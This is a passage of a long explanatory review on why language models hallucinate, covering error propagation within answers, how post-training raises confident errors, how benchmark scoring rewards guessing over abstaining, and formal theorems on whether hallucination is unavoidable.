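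Between 1.7 and 14 billion parameters, both terms shrank, but the variance's share rose from 31 to 49 per cent. Chakrabarti takes this as a sign that risk comes to dominate as models grow. At least part of the rise follows from the algebra. When two distributions are close, the mean of δ is about half its variance, so the squared mean shrinks much faster than the variance as the distributions converge. If the model in the example improves to 0.85 and 0.15, the variance's share rises to more than 99 per cent simply because the model has moved closer to the oracle.

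The model's uncertainty, bias and risk all jump at the first unsupported claim. The uncertainty then falls back within a token, while the risk takes three to five tokens to drop halfway. So the model continues as confidently as before, although some of the tokens it might write would still conflict with the oracle. This fits another of Chakrabarti's results, that semantic entropy flags follow-on errors less often than first ones.

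Chakrabarti then tried to reduce the risk directly. The oracle runs alongside the model, and where it strongly favours a token that the model underrates, the software replaces the model's distribution over a window of two tokens with

q(x) ∝ p_M(x) × exp(−λ(δ(x) − μ)² + νδ(x))

Here μ is the mean of δ. The squared term makes tokens less probable if their δ is far from the mean in either direction, λ sets the strength of this effect, and ν keeps the mean unchanged. In six models from the three families, this adjustment removed between 35 and 74 per cent of the unsupported claims in the rest of the answer. For Qwen3-8B, the rate fell from 34.6 to 12.8 per cent. The answers stayed about as long and contained roughly as many claims. In the Qwen3 and OLMo models, widening the spread of δ instead brought little or no improvement, so the benefit didn't come merely from disturbing the token probabilities.

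The size of the effect is less certain. Chakrabarti chose the best setting for each model after seeing the results, and four of the six models had only 20 to 23 answers each. The method also needs a stronger model at every step, so Chakrabarti describes the figures as a ceiling and does not present the method as a usable decoding rule. The software intervened 16 to 48 times per answer on average, so it may have used the stronger model's knowledge to prevent many new errors instead of stopping old ones from spreading.

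A further experiment addressed that by changing only the words between two consecutive unsupported claims. After the change, the second claim was supported in 21 to 60 per cent of cases. But Chakrabarti had selected cases in which that claim was originally unsupported, so generating the text again without the change would also have corrected some of them. The table of consecutive claims suggests that Qwen3-8B follows an unsupported claim with a supported one about half the time anyway, compared with 33 to 39 per cent after the intervention. Chakrabarti used the same random numbers in both runs, which reduces this problem, but only a comparison with an equally large, arbitrary change to the same words could remove it.

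### Does reasoning before answering help?

Chakrabarti switched off the models' "thinking" mode, in which a model writes out its reasoning before it answers. Many current assistants reason this way, and doing so seems to reduce self-conditioning. In the experiment by Sinha and colleagues, Qwen3 models in thinking mode were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether every earlier answer was wrong or every one was right.

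Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that developers train reasoning models with rewards for correct results, which may weaken the tendency to continue whatever pattern the text contains. This training also has the model work from its own output, mistakes included, so it reduces exposure bias. The second is that the software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, and the model works out each new turn afresh. The reasoning that the researchers inspected did not refer back to earlier answers. Removing the history also helped models that did not reason, which supports the second explanation. Asking those models to check their answers did not fully solve the problem.

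Reasoning also helps within a single reply. DeepSeek-V3 and other large models failed with more than about six numbers when they had to give the total at once. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons first, handled over 100, and GPT-5 handled 2,176 with at least 80 per cent accuracy. Under LeCun's formula, GPT-5 would need an error rate of about one in 10,000 per number to do that, unless it corrected some of its mistakes along the way.

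Recalling a fact differs from doing a sum, which has a method whose steps each give the model something to work with. OpenAI's system card for its reasoning models o3 and o4-mini (April 2025) reported hallucination rates of 33 per cent for o3 and 48 per cent for o4-mini on PersonQA, a set of questions about public figures, compared with 16 per cent for the earlier model o1. These figures can't show that reasoning makes hallucination worse, as many people took them to, because o1 also reasons before it answers. OpenAI noted that o3 makes more claims overall, both right and wrong, and o3 got 59 per cent of the answers right, compared with 47 per cent for o1. The smaller o4-mini, which had less knowledge to draw on, got 36 per cent right.

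Varying the amount of reasoning within one model is a fairer test. In TrapQA, more reasoning greatly helped only two of the four models, Claude and DeepSeek, by letting them use facts they already had. Reasoning can't supply a birthday that a model never learned. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors* suggests that longer reasoning may only make the model give the same wrong date each time.

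## Why does a model answer when it could say it does not know?

A model that never learned a person's birthday can still say that it does not know. Pretraining discourages this answer, so an assistant has to learn to give it in post-training, and it also needs some internal signal of when to give it.

### Familiar names

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found such a sign in Claude 3.5 Haiku, then one of the company's smaller models. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, they replaced parts of the network with a substitute that is easier to interpret, made of "features", patterns of internal activity that each respond to a recognisable theme. They then traced which features strengthened or weakened others as the model answered a question.

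In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features was active by default. When the researchers asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, features that respond to familiar people and known answers suppressed the "can't answer" features, and the model answered "basketball". When they asked about Michael Batkin, an invented name, the "can't answer" features stayed active and the model declined to answer. When the researchers switched on the known-answer features for Batkin, the model consistently answered that he plays chess.

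The same mechanism can fail. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model gave the title of a famous paper on image recognition that other people wrote. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that the name was familiar enough to suppress the refusal, although the model couldn't recall any of Karpathy's papers. Kalai has published many papers but his date of birth is much harder to find, so this might also explain the three birthdays DeepSeek-V3 gave for him, although nobody has examined that model's internals to check.

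*Do I Know This Entity?* (Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues, 2025) used sparse autoencoders to find similar features in Google's Gemma 2 models. Some features responded to films, songs, cities and basketball players that the model could describe correctly, and others to ones it couldn't. The researchers found these features in the base model, but strengthening the "unknown" feature made the assistant version decline questions about famous people, and strengthening the "known" feature made it answer questions about people it knew nothing about. Post-training therefore seems to have attached refusal to a signal that pretraining had already produced.

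Both teams changed the features and saw the answers change, which is stronger evidence than a correlation. But neither measured what share of a model's ordinary errors arises this way. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and their substitute network may not always work like the original. The signal is also too coarse, because it tracks whether a name is familiar rather than whether the model has a particular fact, such as Einstein's shoe size.

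### Confidence before and after post-training

Post-training can teach a model to abstain, but it can also make the model more certain of its errors. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, compared five open base models with their post-trained versions on 22,267 factual questions. The models had 7 to 14 billion parameters and used greedy decoding. The researchers measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens:

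confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

They counted an answer as confident if this came to at least 0.95. For a three-token name, that means the model gave the whole name a probability of at least 0.95³, or about 0.86. The last two columns of the table are calculated from the paper's counts.

| Model | Confident errors, base | Confident errors, post-trained | Ratio | Confident answers that were wrong, base | Confident answers that were wrong, post-trained |
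|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 97 | 1,366 | 14.1 | 3.9% | 24.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 50 | 1,768 | 35.4 | 2.6% | 25.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 38 | 596 | 15.7 | 2.6% | 10.7% |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 56 | 560 | 10.0 | 3.2% | 10.5% |
| Qwen3-14B | 104 | 2,061 | 19.8 | 3.7% | 23.5% |

The 35-fold rise for Qwen3-8B comes from two changes. After post-training, the model was confident 3.6 times as often, and its confident answers were about ten times as likely to be wrong. A confidence of 0.95 suggests an error rate of at most one in 20, or one in seven if each token of a three-token name has a probability of 0.95. All the base models stayed within the one-in-20 limit, but three of the five post-trained models exceeded one in seven.

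The post-trained versions were also less accurate overall, by 8 to 11 percentage points. This explains little of the rise in confident errors, because Mistral-7B's total errors grew by only 22 per cent while its confident errors grew 14-fold. However, the paper's figures are inconsistent. A breakdown in its appendix shows the post-trained models being more accurate than the base models on both sets of questions, and Qwen3-8B's confident errors rising tenfold instead of 35-fold. Every version of the figures shows at least a tenfold rise in confident errors for each pair, so the increase seems real, but the exact ratios are not very reliable. The models are also small by current standards, and larger ones may behave differently.

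An assistant normally receives questions in a chat format, which uses markers to separate the user's words from the assistant's. This format might itself make the model more confident, so Huang and colleagues gave three post-trained models the questions as plain text.

| Model | Base | Post-trained, chat format | Post-trained, plain text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 63 | 1,630 | 864 |
| Llama 3 8B | 18 | 637 | 108 |
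| Qwen3-8B | 92 | 924 | 378 |

Without the chat format, the post-trained models still made 4.1 to 13.7 times as many confident errors as their base versions. (The paper's introduction gives the range as 4.1 to 6.0, which leaves out Mistral-7B.) Huang and colleagues' own counts don't support their conclusion that changes to the parameters account for the vast majority of the increase. Of the confident errors that post-training added, only 51 per cent remained in Mistral-7B without the chat format, 34 per cent in Qwen3-8B and 15 per cent in Llama 3 8B. The base models also received an instruction and two worked examples with the question, while the post-trained models received only the question, so the comparison isn't quite like for like. Post-training and the chat format both seem to matter, but we can't tell from this test exactly how much each contributes.

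The Tülu 3 models help show when the change happens, because their developers released a version after each stage of training. All the versions gave answers about three tokens long, so differences in length can't distort the confidence measure much. The base model made 63 confident errors. Training on instructions raised the number to 258, training on ranked pairs of responses to 621, and training with rewards for checkable results to 852. Confident correct answers became more common too, so the share of confident answers that were wrong rose less steeply, from 4 to 13 per cent.

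Huang and colleagues blame the second of these stages in particular. A common method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), shows the model a preferred and a rejected response and pushes their probabilities apart. The strength of the push is

β × σ(−βΔ)

Here Δ measures how far training has moved the model towards the preferred response, β is a constant, and σ is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ). The push starts at half of β and falls below 2 per cent of β by the time βΔ reaches 4, but it never reaches zero. If a pair concerns a fact the model never learned, training can keep lowering the loss by making the model more certain. This shows that the gap between the two training responses keeps growing, but not that the model must become more certain of false answers to other questions.

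Capping the gap tests this more directly. In Mistral-7B, a cap reduced confident errors by only 2.4 per cent after one pass through the preference data, but by 35.3 per cent, from 2,409 to 1,559, after eight passes. Letting the gap grow without limit can therefore cause confident errors, but the large effect appeared only after repeated training, which had also cut the uncapped model's accuracy from 47.6 to 43.8 per cent.

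### Can a model catch its confident errors while it generates?

Asking again rarely corrects a confident error. When Huang and colleagues drew ten new answers per question at a temperature of 0.7, 68 per cent of Mistral-7B's confident errors persisted, and a new answer was correct only about 7 per cent of the time. Some of this persistence is expected because the errors were selected for high confidence, and an answer with a very high probability will usually come up again. Semantic entropy, which flags answers whose meaning varies between samples, had a detection score of 0.78 on base models but only 0.51 on post-trained ones, which is little better than guessing.

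The researchers also tried five defences that need no further training. Three of them kept at least 97 per cent of the correct answers, and the best of these, DoLa, removed 8.3 per cent of the confident errors. Telling the model to reply "I do not know" if it was unsure removed 5.6 per cent but lost about a third of the correct answers, although the appendix reports that loss for a different model. These tests are harsh because the researchers chose only errors made with high confidence, and hesitant errors should be easier to catch.

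The network still holds information about whether its answer is likely to be right, but its output reflects this poorly. A simple classifier that read the middle and later layers of a Mistral model after DPO could distinguish confident true answers from confident false ones, with a detection score of 0.77 to 0.80. This fits the work on familiar names.

### Why guessing pays

Whether a model learns to guess or to say "I don't know" depends on what its developers reward. Kalai and colleagues, in the 2026 *Nature* article, argue that the field rewards guessing. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". If a model has a probability p of being right, guessing scores p points on average and abstaining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. For example, a random guess at someone's birthday scores an average of 1/365 of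 a point.

A penalty changes this. If a wrong answer costs L points, a guess earns on average

p − L × (1 − p)

which is above 0 only if

p > L / (1 + L)

A penalty of 1 point for a wrong answer makes it worth answering only above 50 per cent confidence, a penalty of 3 above 75 per cent, and a penalty of 9 above 90 per cent. For the blind guess at a birthday, any penalty above 1/364 of a point makes abstaining the better choice. A test can create the same incentive as a penalty of L by instead awarding L/(1 + L) points for abstaining. If "I don't know" earns 0.75 points, a model should answer only if it is more than 75 per cent likely to be right.

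Two OpenAI models show how much the rule matters. On SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, they scored as follows.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, told that errors carry no penalty | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% |

o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in the first two rows, but it also gives nearly four times as many wrong answers. A penalty of 0.09 points per error would put GPT-5-mini ahead. The third row shows that GPT-5-mini could have guessed at the questions it declined. When the prompt told it to make its best guess, it answered almost everything and slightly overtook o4-mini, which got 20.2 per cent right under the same instruction. Only about 9 per cent of GPT-5-mini's additional answers were correct, compared with 43 per cent of the answers it gave without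 that instruction, so it had mostly been abstaining on questions it would have got wrong.

Kalai and colleagues also examined ten influential tests and found that only one, WildBench, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty. A grader following WildBench's instructions could still give "I don't know" a 3 or 4 out of 10 and a fair response that contains hallucinations a 5 or 6.

### Telling the model what an error costs

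Kalai and colleagues propose that tests should penalise errors and state the penalty in the question. They call this an "open rubric", and they tested whether it would encourage developers to adopt a simple method of reducing hallucination. In this method, the model answers each SimpleQA question twice, independently, and judges whether the two answers agree. It gives the first answer if they agree and abstains otherwise.

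This consistency check was run on four models that were at the frontier in late 2025. Each cell shows the average score without the check, then with it.

| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
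| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The share of wrong answers is the first column of scores minus the second. The check cut this share from 28 to 9 per cent for Gemini 3 Pro, from 44 to 14 for GPT-5, from 47 to 15 for Grok 4 and from 30 to 20 for Claude Opus 4.5. But it also lowered accuracy, the first column, for all four models, so a developer who cared only about accuracy would reject the check even though it removed a third to two-thirds of the wrong answers.

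When the prompt stated the scoring rule, the check improved every score, but not all of these gains came from abstaining. With no penalty, abstaining can never raise a score, so the researchers had the model choose the better of its two answers instead. The small gains from this different method don't show that stating the rule lets a model abstain without lowering its score. With a penalty of 1, the check already raised every score when the prompt didn't mention the penalty. The penalty itself, rather than the statement of it, therefore creates most of the incentive to use the check.

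Stating the penalty also made the models more careful, even without any check. GPT-5's score rose from 0.05 to 0.18 and Grok 4's from 0.02 to 0.22. But when the stated penalty was 3 or 9, all four models still scored below zero without the check, so they would have done better to decline every question.

### Objections to the incentive argument

Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield replied to the 2025 version of the paper with an article in *The Conversation* titled *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*. Xing argued that users would abandon a chatbot that answered "I don't know" to even 30 per cent of their questions, and that estimating confidence for every answer would take too much computing. On this view, companies build models that guess because customers want answers, and changing the tests would not reduce that demand.

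The objection has some force, especially about the extra computation, since the consistency check needs two answers and a judgment for every question. But SimpleQA collects questions that are hard for models, so GPT-5-mini's 63 per cent abstention rate on it is weak evidence of how often the model would decline an ordinary request. OpenAI also released that model despite its lower accuracy on the test, so scoreboards evidently put pressure on developers but don't dictate what they do.

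A more direct weakness in the argument is that the experiment trained no models. It shows which method a developer would choose to maximise a score, but not that such choices produced the guessing we see today. In OpenAI's summary, Kalai and colleagues accept that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. Confident errors rose through the training stages of Tülu 3, which fits their account because rewarding only correct results also gives the model nothing for abstaining. But these errors had already quadrupled in the first stage, which trained the model to imitate good responses and used no such reward.

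The threshold also works only if a model can estimate its chance of being right. If a post-trained model assigns 95 per cent confidence to a false answer, a rule to abstain below 75 per cent will not stop that answer, however clearly the prompt states the rule. Penalties could still help if developers used them in training, because penalising confident errors would push the model to lower its confidence. Penalties used only in a test would reveal the overconfidence but not correct it.

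Kalai and colleagues acknowledge two further limits. Users rarely state how sure they want a model to be, so a test without a stated rule is closer to normal use. Sorting responses into correct, wrong and abstaining also leaves out hedged ones such as "I would guess", which may be what a user wants.

### Error rates in late 2026

At least one prominent test already penalises errors. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* asks factual questions about law, health, business, software and other fields. Its net score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which amounts to a penalty of 1. It also reports a "hallucination rate", which is easy to misread:

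hallucination rate = wrong / (wrong + partly correct + not attempted)

The rate leaves out correct answers, so it measures how often a model gave a wrong answer when it failed to give a correct one, not how often its answers are wrong.

| | Correct | Wrong | Declined | Hallucination rate | Wrong, as a share of answers given |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 15 | 5 | 75% | 16% |
| Model B | 20 | 8 | 72 | 10% | 29% |

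Model B has a much lower hallucination rate, but someone who receives an answer from it is almost twice as likely to be misled.

In the latest results, Claude Fable 5.2 at its highest setting leads with 79 per cent accuracy and a net score of 67. It therefore answered about 12 per cent of the questions wrongly, and its hallucination rate is roughly 57 per cent. Two versions of Google's Gemini 4, Carbon and Argon, share the lowest rate, 4 per cent. When these models couldn't give a correct answer, they nearly always declined or gave a partial one, so language models do not inevitably guess at a high rate.

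LFM3-1.7B, a model far smaller than the others, has the third-lowest rate, at 8 per cent. Kalai and colleagues had predicted that a small model might more easily identify the questions it can't answer. For example, a model that can't understand any Māori can decline every question in Māori, whereas a model that understands a little has to assess whether that is enough to answer each one. A small model can also reach a low rate by declining most questions, whether or not it could have answered them.

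Models have improved quickly on this test. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched it in November 2025, the best models scored slightly above 0, so they gave almost as many wrong answers as correct ones. By September 2026, the best scores on the original questions were at least 43, based on the figures for Claude Fable 5 and 5.1. Version 1.1 dropped questions that had become too easy, so its scores are not comparable with the older ones.

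The two Claude models also show that a penalty of 1 may not be enough to discourage guessing. Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Fable 5.1 was more accurate than Fable 5, at 67.2 against 65.4 per cent, but had a higher hallucination rate, at 72.6 against 63.6 per cent. As a share of all questions, wrong answers rose from about 22.0 to 23.8 per cent. This matched the rise in accuracy, so the net scores were level with a penalty of 1. The older model would score higher with a penalty of 3, which suits a user who wants an answer only if it is at least 75 per cent likely to be right.

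## Is hallucination unavoidable for a system that goes beyond its examples?

Several papers since 2024 have proved that language models must hallucinate, yet two versions of Gemini 4 nearly always decline or give a partial answer when they can't give a correct one. Depending on the proof, "must hallucinate" can mean that a model errs on some possible question, even one that nobody will ever ask, or that errors make up at least a certain share of its output. The proofs also make different assumptions about what counts as true and what a model can learn from, and some of these assumptions differ greatly from ordinary use.

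### A question that every model gets wrong

*Hallucination is Inevitable* (Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli, 2024) uses diagonalisation, a method Georg Cantor devised to prove that some infinite sets are larger than others. The paper treats a trained model as a program that returns one answer to each question. All the questions can go into a numbered list, and so can all the models that run within a given time limit. The table shows the start of both lists, with invented answers.

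| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| Model 2 | 4 | 1 | 9 |
| Model 3 | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| "Correct" answer | 5 | 2 | 3 |

The last row adds 1 to each number on the diagonal, which holds Model 1's answer to Question 1, Model 2's answer to Question 2, and so on. Every model is therefore wrong on the question that shares its number, however long the list is. To make every model wrong infinitely often, the proof gives Question n an answer that differs from those of all the first n models. Model 5 is then wrong on Question 5 and on every later one. More training doesn't help, because the list includes each model at every stage of its training.

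The weakness is that the proof defines the correct answers to be different from what the models would say. Xu and colleagues argue that the result applies to real models because their formal world is part of the real one. It does apply to a model that has to answer every question a computer could in principle answer. But they accept that it doesn't account for errors on problems within a model's computational reach, and looking up a birthday is certainly within reach. They also note that the theorem doesn't cover models that learn about the truth from something other than examples, such as a search engine or a calculator.

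The paper's more natural examples are tasks that take too long. The time current models need grows at most polynomially with the length of the input, whereas a list of all strings of n letters from a two-letter alphabet has 2ⁿ entries, which is over a trillion for n = 40. A current model couldn't write out that list, but it could reply that the list is too long. Under the paper's formal definition, even that reply would be a hallucination, because it differs from the one correct output.

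The theorem also does not determine how often errors occur. In *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*, Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) point out that an infinite set of questions can have a tiny total probability of being asked. Suppose users ask Question 1 half of the time, Question 2 a quarter of the time, Question 3 an eighth of the time, and so on. A model that is right on the first 20 questions and wrong on all the others makes errors on infinitely many questions, but on average it gives less than one wrong answer per million questions asked.

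### Generating valid text without knowing the rule

In *Language Generation in the Limit*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024) reached a more hopeful result by studying a game between an adversary and an algorithm. The adversary secretly picks a "language", which is an infinite set of strings, from a list of candidates that the algorithm also has. At each step the adversary reveals one string from the language, and the algorithm must output another string from it that the adversary hasn't yet revealed. The adversary must eventually reveal every string in the language, but never tells the algorithm whether an output was correct. The language represents the valid statements, so an output from outside it is a hallucination. The algorithm succeeds, or "generates in the limit", if it makes finitely many errors.

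Suppose the candidates are all the evenly spaced infinite sequences of whole numbers, and the adversary reveals 5 and 8. The spacing could be 3 or 1, and we can't tell where the sequence starts. But every candidate that contains 5 and 8 also contains 11, 14 and 17, so the algorithm can keep producing correct new numbers without ever identifying the adversary's sequence.

Identifying the secret set is much harder than generating new members of it. The adversary can reveal 0, 1, 2 and so on until the algorithm guesses "all whole numbers from 0 upwards", then reveal −1 and continue until it guesses "from −1 upwards". If the adversary keeps adding lower numbers in this way for ever, the secret set is all the whole numbers, positive and negative, and the algorithm has been wrong infinitely often. E. Mark Gold proved in 1967 that identifying a language from examples alone is impossible in general.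 Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that generating new examples from it is always possible if the candidate languages can be put in a numbered list, even an infinite one.

At step t, their algorithm looks at the first t candidates and drops any that lack a revealed string. It then keeps a remaining candidate only if it lies entirely inside every remaining candidate that comes before it. The kept candidates are therefore nested, and the algorithm outputs a string from the innermost. In the next table, the candidates are, in order, the positive whole numbers, the even ones, the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8. The secret set is the even numbers.

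| Revealed so far | Innermost candidate | Output |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | Positive whole numbers | 1 (wrong) |
| 8, 16 | Even numbers | 2 (right) |
| 8, 16, 24 | Multiples of 4 | 4 (right) |
| 8, 16, 24, 32 | Multiples of 8 | 40 (right) |

The first output fits everything the algorithm has seen but isn't in the set. The later outputs are correct but come from a shrinking part of the set. When the adversary finally reveals 2, it rules out the multiples of 4 and the multiples of 8 as candidates, and the algorithm returns to the even numbers.

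The method works for any list because the secret set eventually joins the nested candidates and stays there. Any earlier candidate that doesn't contain the whole secret set will eventually lack a revealed string. *On Characterizations for Language Generation* (2024) explains that after that, the candidates nested further in are all subsets of the secret set, so generating from them is safe.

Going beyond the examples therefore doesn't by itself force a system to keep making errors, but the algorithm can't determine when it has made its last one. *Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (2024) emphasises that if the list of candidates is finite, every output is correct after a fixed number of examples, whichever language the adversary picked. For infinite lists, the main theorem gives no such number.

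### Validity against breadth

A program that only outputs "I am a language model" never hallucinates. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024) use this example in *On the Limits of Language Generation* to show that avoiding errors is not enough, and ask whether a model can also output everything that is valid. In their version of the problem, the training examples are random draws from the language. A model is consistent if, as the data grow, the probability that it can output anything invalid or repeat a training example goes to 0. It has breadth if the probability that it can output every valid string outside the training data goes to 1.

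"On the Limits of Language Generation" proves that, for most collections of candidate languages, no model that works by predicting the next token can output all the unseen valid strings and nothing else. The result is related to Gold's. If a model could do this, anyone could test whether a string is valid by checking whether the model gives it a probability above 0. Enough such tests would identify the language in the limit, which is impossible for those collections.

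Both definitions are very strict. A model fails at breadth if it misses a single valid string, and it is inconsistent if it gives even one invalid string a probability of one in a trillion. The formula that turns logits into probabilities never gives exactly 0, so a model that samples from its full distribution is inconsistent in this sense whatever it has learned.

The conflict is milder if partial coverage is enough. Panigrahi, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation*, report that Kleinberg and Wei later found an algorithm that, for any numbered list of candidate languages, makes only finitely many errors and still covers at least half of the language, measured along a fixed ordering of the strings. No algorithm can guarantee more than half, because strings that the adversary has already revealed don't count towards its coverage.

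Full breadth also becomes possible for any numbered list if the training data include invalid strings labelled as such. Kalavasis and colleagues see this as a reason to expect post-training to help, since it can provide examples of what a model should not write. Ordinary preference data are a poor substitute for such labels, because the preferred response in a pair may be false.

### How often errors have to occur

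Kleinberg and Mullainathan allow only a finite number of errors. Panigrahi and colleagues relax this and study how often an algorithm errs in the long run. An algorithm "β-generates" if

lim sup (errors in the first t steps / t) ≤ β

as t goes to infinity. The lim sup is the highest level to which the error rate keeps returning. With β = 0, an algorithm may still make infinitely many errors, as long as they become rare enough.

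They prove that this makes a difference with a tree that splits in two at every level. Each node at level i holds i strings, and a language consists of all the strings along one endless path from the root. When the adversary reveals a string from a node, every other string in that node must be valid too, so the algorithm can safely output one of those. But when the adversary reveals a node's last string, the algorithm has to guess which branch the path takes, and the adversary can take the other. This forces one error per level, so the errors never stop, but their rate goes to 0 because deeper nodes hold more strings. The rate is about 2 per cent after the first 100 levels, which contain 5,050 strings, and 0.2 per cent after 1,000 levels.

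For every β above 0 and up to 1, Panigrahi and colleagues also construct a harder collection, for which the lowest error rate an algorithm can achieve is β. At the extreme, where β is 1, the secret set may be any infinite set of positive whole numbers. The adversary reveals a number larger than any that either player has named so far, so every output of the algorithm is wrong. An error is unavoidable every time because nothing revealed so far limits what can come next.

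Accepting more errors doesn't always increase breadth. For any coverage α up to one half and any error rate β above 0, some collection has α and β as its best possible values, and allowing more errors doesn't raise the coverage. Panigrahi and colleagues leave open whether hallucination could increase breadth in other collections. They also point out that an algorithm can have a low error rate even when a large share of its distinct statements are false. If it repeats one correct string 99 times and then outputs one false string, its error rate is 1 per cent, but half of its distinct statements are false. They therefore prove similar results for algorithms that aren't allowed to repeat strings.

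These minimum rates arise only in collections too large to put in a numbered list. All the languages that a computer program can define fit in such a list, so the earlier theorem applies to them and errors can eventually stop. The new results depend on languages that no program can define, such as a path whose every turn is arbitrary. Real collections of arbitrary facts are finite, so the tree at best idealises them. It still shows that errors can be confined to the points where no pattern helps.

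Das and Srivastava reach a harsher conclusion about errors, because they assume that a model has no pattern to follow outside its training data. They say that a model innovates if it gives any probability to statements that aren't in its training data. Let U be the set of unseen statements, with size |U|, and K the largest possible number of true statements. If every training statement is true, a model that hallucinates must innovate, since its false statement can't have come from the data. Conversely, if a model innovates, then

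P(it hallucinates) ≥ 1 − K/|U|

With 1,000 true statements and a million unseen ones, this probability is 99.9 per cent. Das and Srivastava therefore call innovation an "almost characterization" of hallucination. They count a model as hallucinating if it gives any false statement a probability above 0. By a companion theorem, there is also a 99.9 per cent probability that the hallucination rate is at least the innovation rate divided by K + 1. If 30 per cent of a model's output is new, that minimum is only 0.03 per cent. The paper also proves much higher rates, but with less certainty.

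An appendix relaxes this assumption by letting some unseen statements be up to r times as likely to be true as the average one, which changes the bound to 1 − rK/|U|. In the example, the bound falls to zero once r reaches 1,000. A model that can add has at least that much of an advantage on an unseen sum, because it can be almost certain of the right answer. So the theorem gives no reason to expect errors when a model extends a pattern it has good grounds to trust.

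Das and Srivastava also tested the link on 2,350 customer reviews, using models that predict each word from the one to six words before it. The share of output that was new closely tracked the share that a person and four language models judged to be hallucinated. But the judges decided only whether a text could be a review, not whether anything in it was true. Such simple models often write gibberish when they depart from their training text, so the result is weak evidence about plausible falsehoods in modern models.

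### When the examples don't show where a pattern ends

Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2024), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that true training data may not be enough to choose between two models, even when one of them never hallucinates. In their construction, possible statements are numbers between 0 and 1. Every number in one half of the range is valid, but only finitely many in the other half are. The training examples are all valid and come equally from both halves. The learner has to choose between a model that generates numbers evenly from the lower half and one that does so from the upper half.

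The model never errs if it picks the half where every number is valid, but it is wrong essentially every time if it picks the other half, because it almost never hits one of the scattered valid numbers. The learner can't tell the halves apart from the examples if no number appears twice. With 100 examples, a repeat is unlikely if the scatter contains slightly more than 20,000 numbers. More examples don't solve the problem, because a larger scatter would make repeats unlikely again. Whatever method the learner uses, there is a case in which it chooses the wrong model with probability greater than one third.

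This is like the case of Paris and Java, where the training examples fit a pattern but don't show whether it holds for people outside the data. The theorem is stricter than practice in one respect, because the learner must choose between two models that both go far beyond the examples. If it could choose any model, it could pick one that only repeats the training data and never makes an error.

Wu and colleagues therefore ask what a learner needs in order to generalise as well. Their answer is prior knowledge that limits which sets of statements could be the true ones. They measure how much freedom remains by the VC dimension, d, which is the largest number of statements for which every combination of true and false is still possible. If d is finite, a learner can be as informative as the source of its data, for instance by giving as much probability to statements outside the training set,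 while keeping its hallucination rate below ε with a probability of at least 1 − δ. The number of examples it needs is at most of the order of

(d × log(1/ε) + log(1/δ)) / ε

Suppose the learner knows that the valid numbers form one unbroken interval. Then d is 2, and with ε and δ both at 1 per cent the formula gives about 1,400 examples. The learner can fill the gap between the smallest and largest numbers it has seen, so it does go beyond its examples. If it has to learn the birthdays of a million people, d is a million, since each proposed date can be right or wrong independently of the others. The formula then gives about 460 million examples. Both figures leave out the same constant factor. The birthday learner would need so many examples because it can't work out one person's birthday from other people's, so it has to see nearly every birthday that matters.

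### What it costs to avoid errors

The simplest way around all these theorems is not to answer. Xu and colleagues accept that a model that never answers never hallucinates. A model that has memorised correct answers and replies "I don't know" to everything else doesn't hallucinate either. Kalai and colleagues add a calculator to such a system, so that it can also answer sums it hasn't memorised.

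A system that avoids hallucination by relying only on stored answers and rules that guarantee acceptable results gives up much of what people want from a language model. A plain lookup table can't answer a reworded question, even when it contains the answer. To handle new wordings, the system has to determine whether two questions mean the same thing, and it can get this wrong. It also can't write a new poem or suggest a hypothesis unless some rule guarantees that the result is acceptable.

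Suzuki and colleagues also rely on memorisation to prove that errors can become negligible. Their method stores every training prompt with its correct answer and returns an empty string for any other prompt. Given enough correct examples, the probability that a new prompt is missing from the store falls below any chosen level. This holds whatever the correct answers are and however often users ask each question, so the proof needs no assumptions about language. But the amount of data it requires grows exponentially with prompt length. With only 26 letters and a space, there are more than 10²⁸ possible prompts of up to 20 characters, whereas DeepSeek-V3's training text had about 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens.

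A better method can't remove this exponential growth in the worst case. Suzuki and colleagues also prove that for any method and any fixed amount of data, there is a world in which the expected hallucination rate is at least one half. So errors can become negligible in every world, but nobody can say in advance how much data that will take without knowing something about the world. Suzuki and colleagues stress that real models shouldn't need that much data, because language has structure that a model can use. That is plausible, but it means the guarantee doesn't cover how real models generalise.

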